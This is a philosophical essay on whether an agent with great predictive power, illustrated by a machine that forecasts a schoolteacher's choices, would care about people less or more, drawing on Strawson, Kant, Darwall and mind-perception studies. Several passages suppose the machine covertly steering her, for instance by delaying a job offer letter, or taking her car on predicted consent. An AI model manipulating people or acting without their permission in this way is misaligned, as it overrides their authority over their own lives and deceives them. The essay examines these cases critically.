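# Whether greater predictive power changes an agent's moral concern for others

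## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Predictive power is how accurately an agent can anticipate what another will do, think or feel. Everyone can do this to some degree with friends and colleagues. The report's question is whether an agent with a great deal of this power would care about people less or more. This question falls within moral philosophy, psychology and AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might do harm and how to prevent it.

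Suppose a machine predicts a schoolteacher's actions and feelings, and is nearly always right. On Monday it predicts what she will eat on Thursday, which of two job offers she will accept, what she will say when her brother asks for money, and how guilty she will feel afterwards. She still agonises over the job and loses sleep over her brother, which the machine also predicted.

In 1820 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and for which nothing in the future would be uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* turns this intelligence into a demon who could predict every action, emotion and belief in a person's life, and who "might smile condescendingly" while watching that person, as one smiles at a marionette. Laplace gave his intelligence data, laws and computing power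 but did not describe its attitude toward people, and it is not obvious that condescension would follow from its predictive power.

The schoolteacher's case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the machine has less reason to count her as a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. The second is whether it would in fact care about her less. The answers can differ, since a worn-out nurse may have stopped caring about patients who matter as much as they did last year, and a child may grieve for a doll that never had any interests. So an argument that the machine ought to care about the teacher does not show that it will, and a finding that people care less about those they can predict would not show that they are right to.

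The two questions would be connected if we also assumed that the machine is moved by whatever moral reasons it recognises, but that is a large assumption. In *Against Empathy* (2016), a Carnegie Council public talk, the Yale psychologist Paul Bloom repeats David Hume's point against it, that working out the right thing to do is not enough because acting on it also takes some emotional motivation.

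### Patients, agents and concern

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status as mattering morally for one's own sake. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, take this to mean that a being's welfare must be included in the total. Others take it to mean that there are reasons to act for that being's sake even when another act would produce more total welfare. Both readings need the words "for its own sake". Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat humans. Dogs benefit from that rule, but it doesn't make them moral patients, because its purpose is to protect humans.

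A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for its actions. An infant is a moral patient but not an agent. Nearly everybody thinks it is wrong to hurt a baby, but nobody blames one for screaming. Agents that are not patients are rarer, but Gray and Wegner (2009) note in *Moral Typecasting* that people ascribe limited moral agency to corporations. People can blame a company for an oil spill without thinking it can suffer.

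Moral concern means giving weight to another's interests for that other's sake. It differs from holding someone responsible and from respecting their choices. Most people would overrule a seven-year-old who wants to skip the dentist, out of concern for the child. The machine could likewise override the teacher's decision about the job, rightly or wrongly, and still care how her life goes. So losing respect for her choices would not by itself mean losing concern for her.

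What people loosely call empathy includes two more things this report needs to distinguish, cognitive empathy and empathic concern. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person thinks or feels, by whatever means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, someone who infers that a man is sad from his diagnosis of depression has cognitive empathy, even if the observer feels nothing. Empathic concern is warmth and compassion toward another person, with a wish that they fare well. A swindler who knows which widower is lonely and what he longs to hear has cognitive empathy without empathic concern. Bloom calls cognitive empathy "amoral" for this reason, and finds it in successful con men and torturers as well as in people who do good. The reverse also happens, as when an aunt badly wants her nephew to be all right but has no idea why he is miserable.

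Sharing a person's feeling is also different from being concerned for them. Someone who catches another's distress may just become distressed and want to leave the room. Recognizing that someone is in trouble can be enough to produce concern, even without sharing their distress.

Evidence suggests that understanding what others think and feel is partly separate from sharing their feelings, so one ability can be more impaired than the other. *Dissecting empathy* links psychopathic traits to trouble resonating with others' feelings and autistic traits to trouble taking their perspective. The evidence is weaker for the common description of psychopaths as people who read minds normally but don't share others' feelings. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both abilities, with only slightly larger deficits in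 shared feeling.

### Agency and experience

Ordinary people seem to use something close to these philosophers' categories when they judge what has a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used online surveys to compare 13 characters: a frog, a spaniel, a chimpanzee, a seven-week fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot called Kismet, and the respondent. Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, and six others collected personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. In the pain survey, for example, respondents went through all 78 pairs of characters and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. The team analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

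They then averaged the scores and ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that explain the correlations among many measures. It produced two dimensions, which the team named Experience and Agency. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance and covered eleven capacities, with hunger, fear and pain the most closely tied to it. Agency accounted for 8% and covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Adult humans scored high on both. The baby and the dog were rated as having experience but not much agency, and God and the robot showed the opposite pattern.

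Two of the personal judgments also split between agency and experience. Judgments of which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with perceived agency (0.82) than with perceived experience (0.22). Judgments of which character it would be more painful to harm correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency goes with responsibility and perceived experience with rights. The Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) makes the same point with the remark that with experience comes "a suite of inalienable rights".

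If being predictable makes the schoolteacher seem less in control of herself, it reduces her perceived agency. She still seems just as capable of fear and pain, so concern for her should remain if it depends on perceived experience. But in the survey, the wish to save a character from destruction and the wish to make it happy correlated with both perceived agency and perceived experience. Someone who comes to seem less like an agent might therefore receive less goodwill as well as less blame.

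In their supporting material, Gray and colleagues defined emotion recognition as understanding how others are feeling, which is cognitive empathy under another name. It loaded mainly on agency (0.83, against 0.54 on experience), so their respondents treated skill at reading feelings as closer to planning than to having feelings.

Studies disagree about the two-part structure of mind perception. The 2007 correlations with moral judgments rest on 13 characters, and the first factor explained most of the variance. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) had a total of 270 undergraduates rate about forty entities, from a rock to a murderer to Google, and found a single dimension running from no mind to full mind. They used at most 11 capacities and acknowledge that a longer list might change the result. Weisman and colleagues,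 using 40 capacities, found three dimensions. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports two factors much like the 2007 pair, except that morality loaded on Experience instead of Agency.

So the number of dimensions is unsettled. This matters because if people perceive minds on one scale, whatever makes the teacher look less like an agent should also make her look less like a patient. Gray and Wegner's typecasting hypothesis implies the opposite, since it holds that people who see someone as an agent tend to see them less as a patient, and vice versa. In one of their studies, 69 people read that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cut Roger's leg. Pictures showed each of them as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants held the younger Sam less responsible and thought the younger Roger felt more pain. Children differ from adults in many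 ways besides agency, so this study alone cannot establish the trade-off. If the trade-off is real, a predictor who stopped seeing the teacher as responsible might see her as more vulnerable.

### Prediction and determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human choices. Neither determinism nor predictability implies the other, although the philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism as predictability.

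A system can be deterministic even if no forecaster can predict it. In a chaotic system, each state strictly fixes the next, but a tiny error about the starting point grows until the forecast is worthless. An intelligence inside a world like ours also couldn't have the computing power to work out that world's whole future. Predictability doesn't require determinism either. Imagine a world that runs on strict laws except that, once in a thousand years, a particle appears somewhere from nothing. Determinism is false there, but the teacher's week is as easy to foresee as it was before. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that, for humans and other finite agents, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all".

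The machine's success therefore does not prove that the teacher's choices were determined. If they were, that was already true before anyone built the machine. An argument that determinism undermines blame or moral standing applies equally to every person and to the machine, and better forecasts do not strengthen it. They might, however, change how vividly the predictor sees the causes of a person's choices.

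It also matters which causes those are. A forecaster may know that the teacher will take the nearer job because her mother is ill and she wants to be close by. That prediction is based on her reasons. A prediction based on the state of her neurons could be just as accurate but give a very different picture of her.

### How prediction could lower or raise concern

One way greater predictive power could reduce moral concern is by making others seem less responsible for their acts. A machine that can trace each of the teacher's acts to its causes may give up resentment and gratitude, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson counted among the "reactive attitudes", and begin to manage her instead. Managing someone does not by itself lead to indifference, since people manage infants and love them.

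Greater predictive power might make it unnecessary to ascribe minds to others. People usually predict one another's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Psychologists have tested a related question, whether wanting to predict something leads people to see more mind in it. But a machine that predicted behaviour from brain scans or shopping records might never need to represent anyone as afraid. It is unclear how much this would weaken moral concern, because Theriault and Young (2014) argue that the intentional stance does not account for moral concern, which also requires attributing felt emotion. A chess player, for example, can ascribe plans to a computer opponent without worrying about its feelings.

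As the machine gets better at predicting the teacher, it can also exploit her more easily, because it can steer her with less effort and has less need to bargain with her or keep her trust. It could then treat her worse without caring about her any less. If it never gave her interests any weight, better prediction only removes its practical reasons for treating her well.

On the other hand, prediction could reveal suffering. Much harm happens because nobody notices it, and the machine's predictions include the guilt and the sleepless nights. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, warns against concluding that a being lacks moral standing because we cannot read its preferences. The warning is about how humans might treat artificial minds, but any agent could make the same mistake, and one that can read others' preferences is less likely to. Still, information about suffering,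 which the swindler also has, helps only if the agent already gives suffering some weight.

The remaining possibility is that modelling a feeling involves sharing it, so an accurate enough model of the teacher's grief would itself be something like grief. Bloom describes experiments in which the same brain regions respond when people feel pain and when they watch someone else in pain. He also describes one in which that response dropped when the man receiving the shocks supported a rival football team. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners. Imagining another's pain reliably prompts concern in healthy people, but it did not evoke empathy in highly psychopathic prisoners. If sharing a feeling depends on the observer's loyalties and kind of brain, it is an open question whether a machine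 would do it at all.

### What could count as evidence

Philosophers can address the question about reasons by argument. They can work out, for instance, whether a proposed ground of moral status depends on being hard to predict, but not what any actual agent will feel. Decision theorists can take a welfare weight, meaning how much another's good counts in an agent's choices, and calculate how better prediction affects the agent's behaviour. Because the weight is an input to that calculation, they cannot use the result to determine what the weight should be or whether it will stay the same.

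Surveys record whether people think that someone whose choices a machine predicts perfectly is still free or blameworthy. The respondents may be wrong, and they are judging as observers rather than making the predictions themselves. Experiments test the question about attitudes more directly, because a psychologist can randomly assign people to explain, predict or imagine another person and then measure what changes. But a laboratory can increase people's predictive power only slightly in an afternoon, and the subjects already have ordinary human concern for others. Comparisons between people who are good and bad at reading others cover a wider range of ability, but a correlation between ability and concern may have the reverse cause, since people who care about others may pay closer attention to them and so become better at reading them.

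Tests of AI systems are the only evidence about nonhuman predictors. They measure how accurately a system predicts people's behavior and how it treats them. But developers train these systems to be helpful as well as capable, so a chatbot's kindness to the schoolteacher could come entirely from that training, not from how well it predicts her.

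## Philosophical argument: determinism and the attitudes people take to one another

Philosophers who ask whether knowing the causes of someone's behaviour should change one's feelings about them usually start from *Freedom and Resentment*, a British Academy lecture by P. F. Strawson (1962). Strawson tried to settle a dispute between two camps he called optimists and pessimists. Optimists thought blame and punishment would make sense even if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour effectively. Pessimists thought nobody could deserve blame unless determinism was false. Strawson thought both camps had overlooked what it is like to be involved with other people.

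### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Strawson's reactive attitudes are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show. They include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, as well as indignation on behalf of others and guilt about oneself. If a man treads on someone's hand, it may hurt just as much if he slipped while trying to help as if he did it out of contempt, but the victim will resent the contempt far more. Similarly, people are much more grateful for a benefit that someone meant them to have than for one that was a side effect of some other plan. All these attitudes rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

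Resentment can fade for two different reasons. An excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", changes how the victim sees the injury. The victim still demands goodwill from the person who caused it, but learns that this goodwill was never lacking. An exemption, such as "he's only a child" or "he's a hopeless schizophrenic", changes how the victim sees the person, and the victim stops demanding goodwill from him.

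Better prediction would make it easier to judge excuses. A machine that could work out why a schoolteacher missed her brother's birthday could tell forgetfulness from spite. It might clear her of things he still holds against her, and it would also detect some spite that he had mistaken for forgetfulness. Neither finding would be a reason to stop treating her as a responsible adult.

Exemptions lead to what Strawson called the objective attitude, which means seeing a person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". One can fight or negotiate with such a person, but only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. The attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger or the love that two adults feel for each other. Strawson added that parents of young children hold neither this attitude nor its opposite in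 a pure form, because they are dealing with someone who is gradually becoming responsible.

People can also take the objective attitude toward normal adults, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy, or to escape what Strawson called "the strains of involvement". A woman might get through dinner with her overbearing father by studying his behavior with detachment. But Strawson thought humans cannot keep this up for long.

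### Strawson's two replies to determinism

Strawson asked whether determinism, if true, would mean that everyone should always take the objective attitude toward everyone. He gave two replies, one about human nature and one about incapacity.

Strawson argued that people could not give up ordinary relationships even if they accepted determinism, because their commitment to these relationships runs too deep for a theory to dislodge. He therefore thought it useless to ask whether giving them up would be rational. If people did have the choice, he argued, they should decide by what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant.

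The reply about incapacity was that people adopt the objective attitude toward someone because he is deluded, say, or very young, and so unfit for ordinary adult relationships. They never adopt it because they believe his behaviour was determined. Determinism does not imply that everyone is deluded or that nobody knows what they are doing. It also could not imply that everyone is abnormal, since abnormality cannot be universal.

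The reply about human nature does not apply to a machine. Strawson said only that constant objectivity was practically inconceivable "for us as we are", and a predictor that never had friends or parents might find it easy. For such a predictor, only the reply about incapacity remains, and that reply has serious problems.

The philosopher Paul Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, objects that Strawson confused being abnormal with being incapacitated. Everyone could lack some capacity, even though it is contradictory to say that everyone is abnormal. If all humans were blind, for example, blindness would be normal, but nobody would be able to see. So a pessimist can say that determinism deprives everyone of a capacity that blame requires, and Strawson said too little about the required capacities to rule this out.

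Russell also separates a general tendency to feel resentment from particular instances of it. Human nature may guarantee the tendency without justifying any of the instances. He imagines people discovering that everyone is secretly controlled in some way. They would still be prone to resentment, but they would have reason to think each instance of it misplaced. Similarly, if the machine secretly steered the teacher into a decision, it would have no good reason to resent her for it. But that would be because it had steered her, and a machine that only foresaw her decision would not have controlled it.

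Strawson eventually gave up part of his case in a 1995 exchange with the philosopher Rajendra Prasad, which De Mesel (2022) recounts in *Taking the Straight Path*. Strawson had argued that determinism is harmless because it brings about none of the conditions he had listed as making reactive attitudes inappropriate, such as ignorance and delusion. Prasad pointed out that this works only if the list is complete. Determinism might make the attitudes inappropriate directly, and to assume that it can't would be assuming the conclusion. Strawson agreed that his argument was either invalid or question-begging.

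He replaced it with a more traditional account. On this account, a person acts freely if nothing compels her, she has the means and opportunity to do otherwise, she knows what she is doing and is aware of other possibilities, and she chooses in light of her own beliefs and preferences. He thought determinism contradicted none of these conditions, which made him a compatibilist, someone who thinks freedom and determinism can both exist.

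### From perfect prediction to the objective attitude

Strawson was writing about determinism, and a machine that forecasts the teacher's week raises a slightly different problem. An argument that its success should lead it to care less about her could go like this:

1. The machine predicts what the teacher will do from causes that are in place before she decides.
2. If causes already in place settle what she will do, she cannot do otherwise.
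3. Resentment and gratitude are appropriate only toward someone who could have done otherwise.
4. An agent that gives up resentment and gratitude toward someone has only the objective attitude left.
5. An agent that takes the objective attitude toward someone gives her interests less weight.

Accurate forecasts do not by themselves establish determinism, but suppose the machine has other evidence that earlier causes settled her choice.

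It still would not follow that the teacher cannot do otherwise in the sense that matters for blame. When people say that she could have lent her brother the money, they usually mean that she had it and that nothing stopped her from lending it. According to De Mesel, Strawson thought that defending an unhelpful man by saying that helping "simply wasn't in his nature" would reinforce the criticism. If so, a machine that foresees the teacher's refusal because it knows she is mean has better grounds for blaming her than a stranger has. Kant also thought that conduct could be calculated in advance and still be free.

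Others deny that blame requires the ability to do otherwise. For the philosopher John Martin Fischer, whom De Mesel discusses, it is enough that the action came from a process that belongs to the agent and responds to reasons. R. Jay Wallace, in Russell's summary, requires the power to grasp moral reasons and to regulate one's behaviour by them. The machine's forecasts could be evidence of this power. It may predict that the teacher will return the extra change a shop gave her, based on the fact that she responds to moral reasons. Critics answer that having such powers does not give her ultimate control over how she uses them on a given day.

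Derk Pereboom rejects all these defences of blame. *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* summarises his position, called "hard incompatibilism". It holds that nobody could truly deserve blame if causes beyond their control determined what they did, and that the kind of chance the most plausible rival theories rely on would not make anyone deserve it either. Whether he is right does not depend on how well anyone can forecast the teacher's choices.

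Reactive attitudes involve expecting goodwill from people in the sense of demanding it, which is compatible with predicting that they won't show it. A woman who is certain that her husband will forget their anniversary again can resent it when he does, perhaps more than if it had come as a surprise. This answers a shorter argument from prediction to the objective attitude, which doesn't rely on determinism: a perfect predictor is never surprised, and so has no expectations for anyone to disappoint.

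Persuasion is a harder case. Someone arguing with a friend ordinarily doesn't know which remark will work, so she gives her reasons and waits for an answer. The machine knows in advance what every possible remark would do. The teacher will take the job nearby if it mentions her sick mother, and the other job if it mentions the pension. For the machine, choosing what to say comes close to choosing what she does. It could still tell her only relevant truths and answer her objections, just as a doctor who knows that fear would work on a patient can quote the survival rates instead. So the machine can still reason with her, but perfect prediction makes managing her far easier and blurs the difference between the two. I think this is a better argument than the one from determinism, because it depends on the predictive power itself.

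### Whether care survives the loss of blame

Suppose the machine gives up resentment and gratitude. Wolf (1981), in *The Importance of Free Will*, described what she thought would remain if humans did this. People would still lock up thieves and say thank you, but only as reinforcement, to shape others' characters to suit their own needs. They would choose friends as they now choose clothes or furniture, for being both pleasing and practical. They might become strongly attached to one another, as people do to their cars and pets, but without admiration, respect or gratitude, the words "friendship" and "love" would seem empty.

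Sommers (2007), in *The Objective Attitude*, replies that the coldness in these passages is Wolf's own addition. As he defines it, taking the objective attitude means only seeing people as natural beings who cannot deserve praise or blame. He imagines a woman called Sally who tries to live this way. When a burglar empties her house, she is furious, grieves for her honeymoon photographs, and wants him in jail so that he won't do it again. But she thinks he could no more have refrained than a tree could have refrained from falling on the house, so on reflection she finds resentment irrational. When a stranger drives over to return her lost wallet, Sally warmly appreciates the gesture and the woman, but doesn't think the woman deserves credit for being kind.

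Sommers makes a similar point about love. People know that their dogs' affection comes from breeding, feeding and long walks, and they don't find it any less genuine. He sees no reason why a husband's love should be less real because heredity and experience produced it. He thinks human love is richer than a dog's because humans are more complicated, and that moral responsibility doesn't explain the difference.

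Wolf's picture seems to combine an absence of blame with a good deal of selfishness, since her people manage one another for their own ends. Strawson's account does not require this selfishness, because he said that one can handle people in one's own interest, one's side's, society's "or even theirs". Sally, however, was a warm person before she read any philosophy. Her example shows that someone can combine concern with the objective attitude, but not that the attitude produces concern, or that an agent that began without any would acquire it.

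Sommers also doubts Strawson's claim that humans could never live like this. He compares the commitment to blame with the faith of Joshua, an Orthodox Jew from Brooklyn who gradually stops believing in God over several years of reading. Joshua still feels guilty when he doesn't fast on Yom Kippur, but his outlook has changed in ways he would once have thought impossible. Sommers expects most people could weaken their commitment to blame to a similar extent, without ever quite losing it.

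Pereboom agrees that love survives, and he proposes replacements for some of the attitudes that would be lost. Allais reports two of these in *Freedom and Forgiveness*: sadness at having done wrong would replace guilt, and gladness without any thought of praiseworthiness would replace gratitude. Allais points out that these feelings differ significantly in content from the originals. Pereboom also denies that people who give up blame must take the objective attitude. Sommers suspects that he and Pereboom mean different things by the term. The disagreement seems to matter little here, since both keep love and compassion.

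According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, Pereboom justifies locking up dangerous people as a kind of quarantine, which requires only that they are dangerous. So he has to explain why the state should not confine people who it can predict will do harm but who haven't done any yet. One can reply that, with today's forecasts, too many of those people would turn out to be harmless, but that reply would fail if a machine's forecasts were nearly always right. Someone who believes in desert could still object that the person has done nothing wrong, but without desert one must appeal to the person's interests, such as staying free, and weigh them against those of the future victim. Giving up the idea of blame could so leave a person less protected, even from an agent that cares about him.

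### Horror and sympathy for Robert Harris

Learning the causes of someone's behaviour can also increase concern for him. In *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), the philosopher Gary Watson discussed the murderer Robert Harris. Watson, as Russell summarises him, first described a crime so cruel that readers feel little but outrage. He then described Harris's brutal childhood and adolescence, which do much to explain how Harris became capable of it. Although nothing in this history shows that Harris didn't know what he was doing, readers begin to waver between seeing him as a victimizer and as a victim. Watson added the disturbing thought that, if determinism is true, anyone with the same nature and upbringing would have become just as evil.

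Some horror remains alongside the sympathy. Agule argues that blame and sympathy are both fitting responses to wrongdoers with histories like Harris's, and that the two conflict. If that is right, an agent that knew Harris's whole past would have reason to feel both.

People may be moved more by the suffering in Harris's past than by the fact that his crime had causes. A murderer who grew up rich and adored would also have a causal history, but few readers would pity him for it. Knowledge of causes should therefore increase concern mainly when the causes are misfortunes. Psychologists have tested the related question of whether people blame less when they hear causal explanations or come to doubt free will.

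Watson also drew an awkward consequence from Strawson's theory, which McKenna (1998) tries to answer in *The limits of evil and the role of moral address*. If blaming someone means addressing a moral demand to him, blame seems to make sense only if he can understand the demand. A man so evil that no moral appeal could reach him would then be exempt from blame because of his extreme evil. Even if this is right about blame, he would still be a moral patient, because someone who can't be moved by moral argument can still be in pain.

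Indignation can reduce concern. Strawson held that it involves a partial withdrawal of goodwill, and that people who feel it are more willing to accept the offender's suffering as part of his punishment. An agent without indignation would lack this motive for letting people suffer. Sommers expects compassion to increase for a similar reason, as hatred of criminals gives way to interest in what made them the way they are.

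### Predicting someone instead of believing her

Even a kind predictor might wrong the teacher by the way it thinks about her. Marušić and White (2018) argue in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* that people owe one another a certain regard in their beliefs as well as in their actions, a view they call a "Strawsonian epistemology". In one of their examples, a remorseful partner promises never to betray your trust again. You could believe them, distrust them, or work out from their character and circumstances that there is a 60 percent chance they will do as they say. In the third case, you form a view about your partner's future without either believing or distrusting them.

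A second example comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. In Ripley's room, Marge finds a ring she gave her missing fiancé, and she shows it to the fiancé's father as evidence of foul play. He dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Marušić and White think the basic wrong is that he refuses to reason with her. He explains why she has the suspicion but never addresses whether the ring supports it.

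Marušić and White try to explain how a belief could wrong someone even if the evidence supports it. They argue that evidence about a speaker's reliability is only one legitimate basis for believing what she says. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, they hold that people are also entitled to accept what a rational person tells them unless there is a special reason for doubt. When both bases are available, they argue, morality can require taking her word. They do not say that it always does, and they accept that the objective attitude is sometimes the right one. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the idea that a belief can wrong anyone.

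Suppose the teacher promises to visit her mother on Sunday, and the machine already knows whether she will. If she won't, it has an excellent reason not to believe her, and if she will, it learns nothing from her promise. It seems harsh to say the machine wrongs her merely by knowing this, since it can hardly make itself forget. But it no longer relies on her word at all, and most people would mind that.

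The accusation is stronger where the machine fails to answer the teacher's reasons, because foreknowledge doesn't prevent it from answering them. A tutor who has heard the same objection from fifty students can still take it seriously when the next one raises it. If the machine treats the teacher's objections only as symptoms to explain, it is doing what the father did to Marge, however accurate its explanation. It might do this while caring a great deal about her happiness, just as the partner who calculates the 60 percent may be frightened and very much in love.

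### Losing respect and losing concern

The weakest step in the argument from prediction is the last one, from the objective attitude to giving someone's interests less weight. An agent that takes this attitude toward the teacher stops demanding goodwill from her and holding her to account. It may also stop taking her word and answering her arguments. These changes concern her as a moral agent, but her fear and sleepless nights are as bad for her as before. Strawson's examples of people whom others see objectively include those with severe delusions, and relatives often look after them with great devotion.

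An agent that takes the objective attitude toward someone can manage them for their own good but won't necessarily do so. A vet and a pest controller can both see an animal as something to handle, but they differ in whether they want it to live. The machine's treatment of the teacher would likewise depend on how much weight it already gave her interests.

A machine that did care about her would have some reason to leave her alone, because she wants to run her own life and would be upset to find that someone else was running it. But this reason holds only if she would find out, or if her independence counts as part of her good. Suppose the machine delays one of the job offers by a day, knowing that she will then accept the other, be happier for it, and never learn why the letter was late. If it cares only about her happiness, it has no reason not to do this, but if it respects her, it will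 let both letters arrive on time.

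## Philosophical argument: whether moral status depends on being hard to predict

Being hard to predict doesn't generally make something more important. If it were part of what makes someone a moral patient, a machine that foresaw everything the schoolteacher did would have less reason to count her interests. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom compares kicking over a pyramid of pebbles with kicking a dog. Kicking the pebbles may wrong the person who stacked them, but it can't wrong the pyramid, which feels no pain and has no preferences. Yet it would be much harder to predict where each pebble will land than to predict that the dog will yelp and run.

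Predictability also depends on the predictor as well as the teacher. The machine can predict her well, her brother can predict her fairly well, and a stranger can hardly predict her at all. If her moral status depended on predictability, it would be lower for the machine than for the stranger. It would also fall once the machine had processed another year of her bank statements, even though she hadn't changed.

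Schwitzgebel and Mara (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that anyone who gives one being more moral consideration than another should be able to point to a relevant difference between them, and that only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. Two teachers with the same thoughts, feelings and friendships don't differ psychologically, even if the machine has data on only one of them. Being predicted may be a kind of social relationship, but the relationships that usually matter here, such as parenthood, give people extra duties. It is hard to see how reading a person's bank statements could release someone from duties he already had to that person.

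### Suffering, reason and the standing to make claims

Jeremy Bentham thought the important question about animals was whether they can suffer, and Peter Singer based his case for giving animals' interests equal consideration on the same capacity. On this account, being predictable does not reduce someone's moral status. If the machine knows that the teacher's tooth will start to ache at three on Thursday morning, the tooth will still hurt just as much. If anything, foresight gives the machine more reason to act, just as a driver who knows that a child is about to run into the road has a duty to brake that a surprised driver could not have fulfilled.

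The result is the same if moral status depends on having interests more generally. *Moral Status* defends this view and explains that cars have no moral status because nothing can go well or badly for them. The teacher's week can go badly for her even if the machine predicted on Monday exactly how it would go.

Predictability seems a greater threat to moral status if that status rests on rational autonomy. Kantians base a person's worth on her capacity to govern herself by reason, and someone whose decisions can be worked out in advance may seem to lack that capacity. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant granted that if we knew every motive in a man's character and every outside circumstance that could affect him, we could calculate his future conduct with "as great certainty as a lunar or solar eclipse", but he maintained that the man would still be free.

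Kant explained this by saying that we can consider a person in two ways. As someone who appears in time, the man has a past that fixes what he does next, and the observer calculates from that past. But Kant believed that time belongs only to how things appear. As he is in himself, the man is not in time, so nothing earlier determines his will. He makes his own character and all the conduct that follows from it. So the observer's forecast is accurate because it follows a character for which the man is responsible.

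This defence requires a lot of metaphysics. Kant rejected the easier view that a person is free so long as the causes of his action are his own thoughts and desires. He compared that to the freedom of a turnspit, a roasting device that turns by itself once wound up. He also accepted that if people really existed in time, rather than only appearing to, their freedom "could not be saved". Readers who reject his theory of time therefore can't be reassured by the eclipse remark. But even for them, the threat to freedom comes from past causes, not from the forecast.

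Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, puts more weight on the position of the person who has to decide. Suppose the machine leaves the teacher its forecast about the two jobs in a sealed envelope. She still has to choose between the jobs. If she opens the envelope and reads that she will take the nearer one, she can ask herself whether that is a good idea, and she might turn it down out of annoyance. She can still weigh reasons, which is the capacity Kantians value.

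A predictor this good would probably also reason far better than the teacher does, which might give it a higher moral status than hers. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel asks whether beings with vastly more of whatever gives humans their status might outrank humans, as most people think humans outrank frogs. He notes that we don't normally give more rational people greater moral consideration, which suggests a threshold above which everyone counts equally. If there is no such threshold, the machine's interests might take priority over hers when they conflict. But this would be because of the machine's own capacities, so an equally intelligent machine with no information about her would outrank her too.

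Stephen Darwall bases the dignity of persons on their standing to make claims on one another. Suppose a man on a bus is standing on the teacher's foot. Her pain gives anyone on the bus some reason to want him to move. When she tells him to get off, she gives him a further reason, which depends on her authority to demand this. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls this a "second-personal reason" and thinks that rights, obligations and respect for persons all involve such reasons. In *from the second person*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he uses the interview itself as an example. He had agreed to it, so the interviewer could send his questions with the expectation, "not just the prediction", that Darwall would answer them.

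A machine that foresees the teacher's demand has no less reason to comply with it, but it may not wait for her to make it. Suppose the machine correctly predicts that she would let it use her car on Saturday, and takes the car without asking. She is no worse off than if it had asked, but she never gave permission, and a correct prediction that she would have given it isn't the same thing. Doctors treat unconscious patients according to what the patients would probably say, but only because they can't ask them. Perfect prediction makes asking seem pointless in every case, so the teacher could keep her authority to grant or refuse requests but hardly ever get to use it.

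This is real damage, but it affects her as a moral agent, not as a moral patient. Babies can't make claims on anyone, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that they have full moral status as common sense. Philosophers have found it very difficult, though, to explain why babies have this status and most animals don't.

Prediction could remove a reason for concern according to some contractarians, who think moral rules bind people because everyone gains from a bargain to follow them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that contractarians may have to give extra weight to the interests of AIs that could greatly help or harm humans. By the same reasoning, if the machine can foresee and get around every threat or refusal the teacher might make, she has little to bargain with, and these contractarians would have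 to say that it owes her little. I take this as a reason to doubt that kind of contractarianism. It gives the same result for babies and dogs, who have nothing to bargain with whether or not anyone can predict them.

### Martians who predict by physics alone

A good enough predictor might not need the idea that the teacher has a mind. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you work out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner, and Laplace's intelligence does it for the whole universe. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The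 prediction fails if something stops the clock from working as designed, such as somebody pumping it full of liquid helium.

Taking the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's list of basic wants includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. This method works on people almost all the time, and it also works on other mammals, chess computers and, in a very modest way, thermostats. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds no predictive power, because you already knew it wouldn't move. Dennett holds that anything really does have beliefs if this method yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

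The philosopher Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians to whom humans are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. When they look at Wall Street, they see swarms of subatomic particles, and they can calculate days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. They never treat anybody as believing or wanting anything. So humans seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who aren't clever enough to predict them without the idea of belief.

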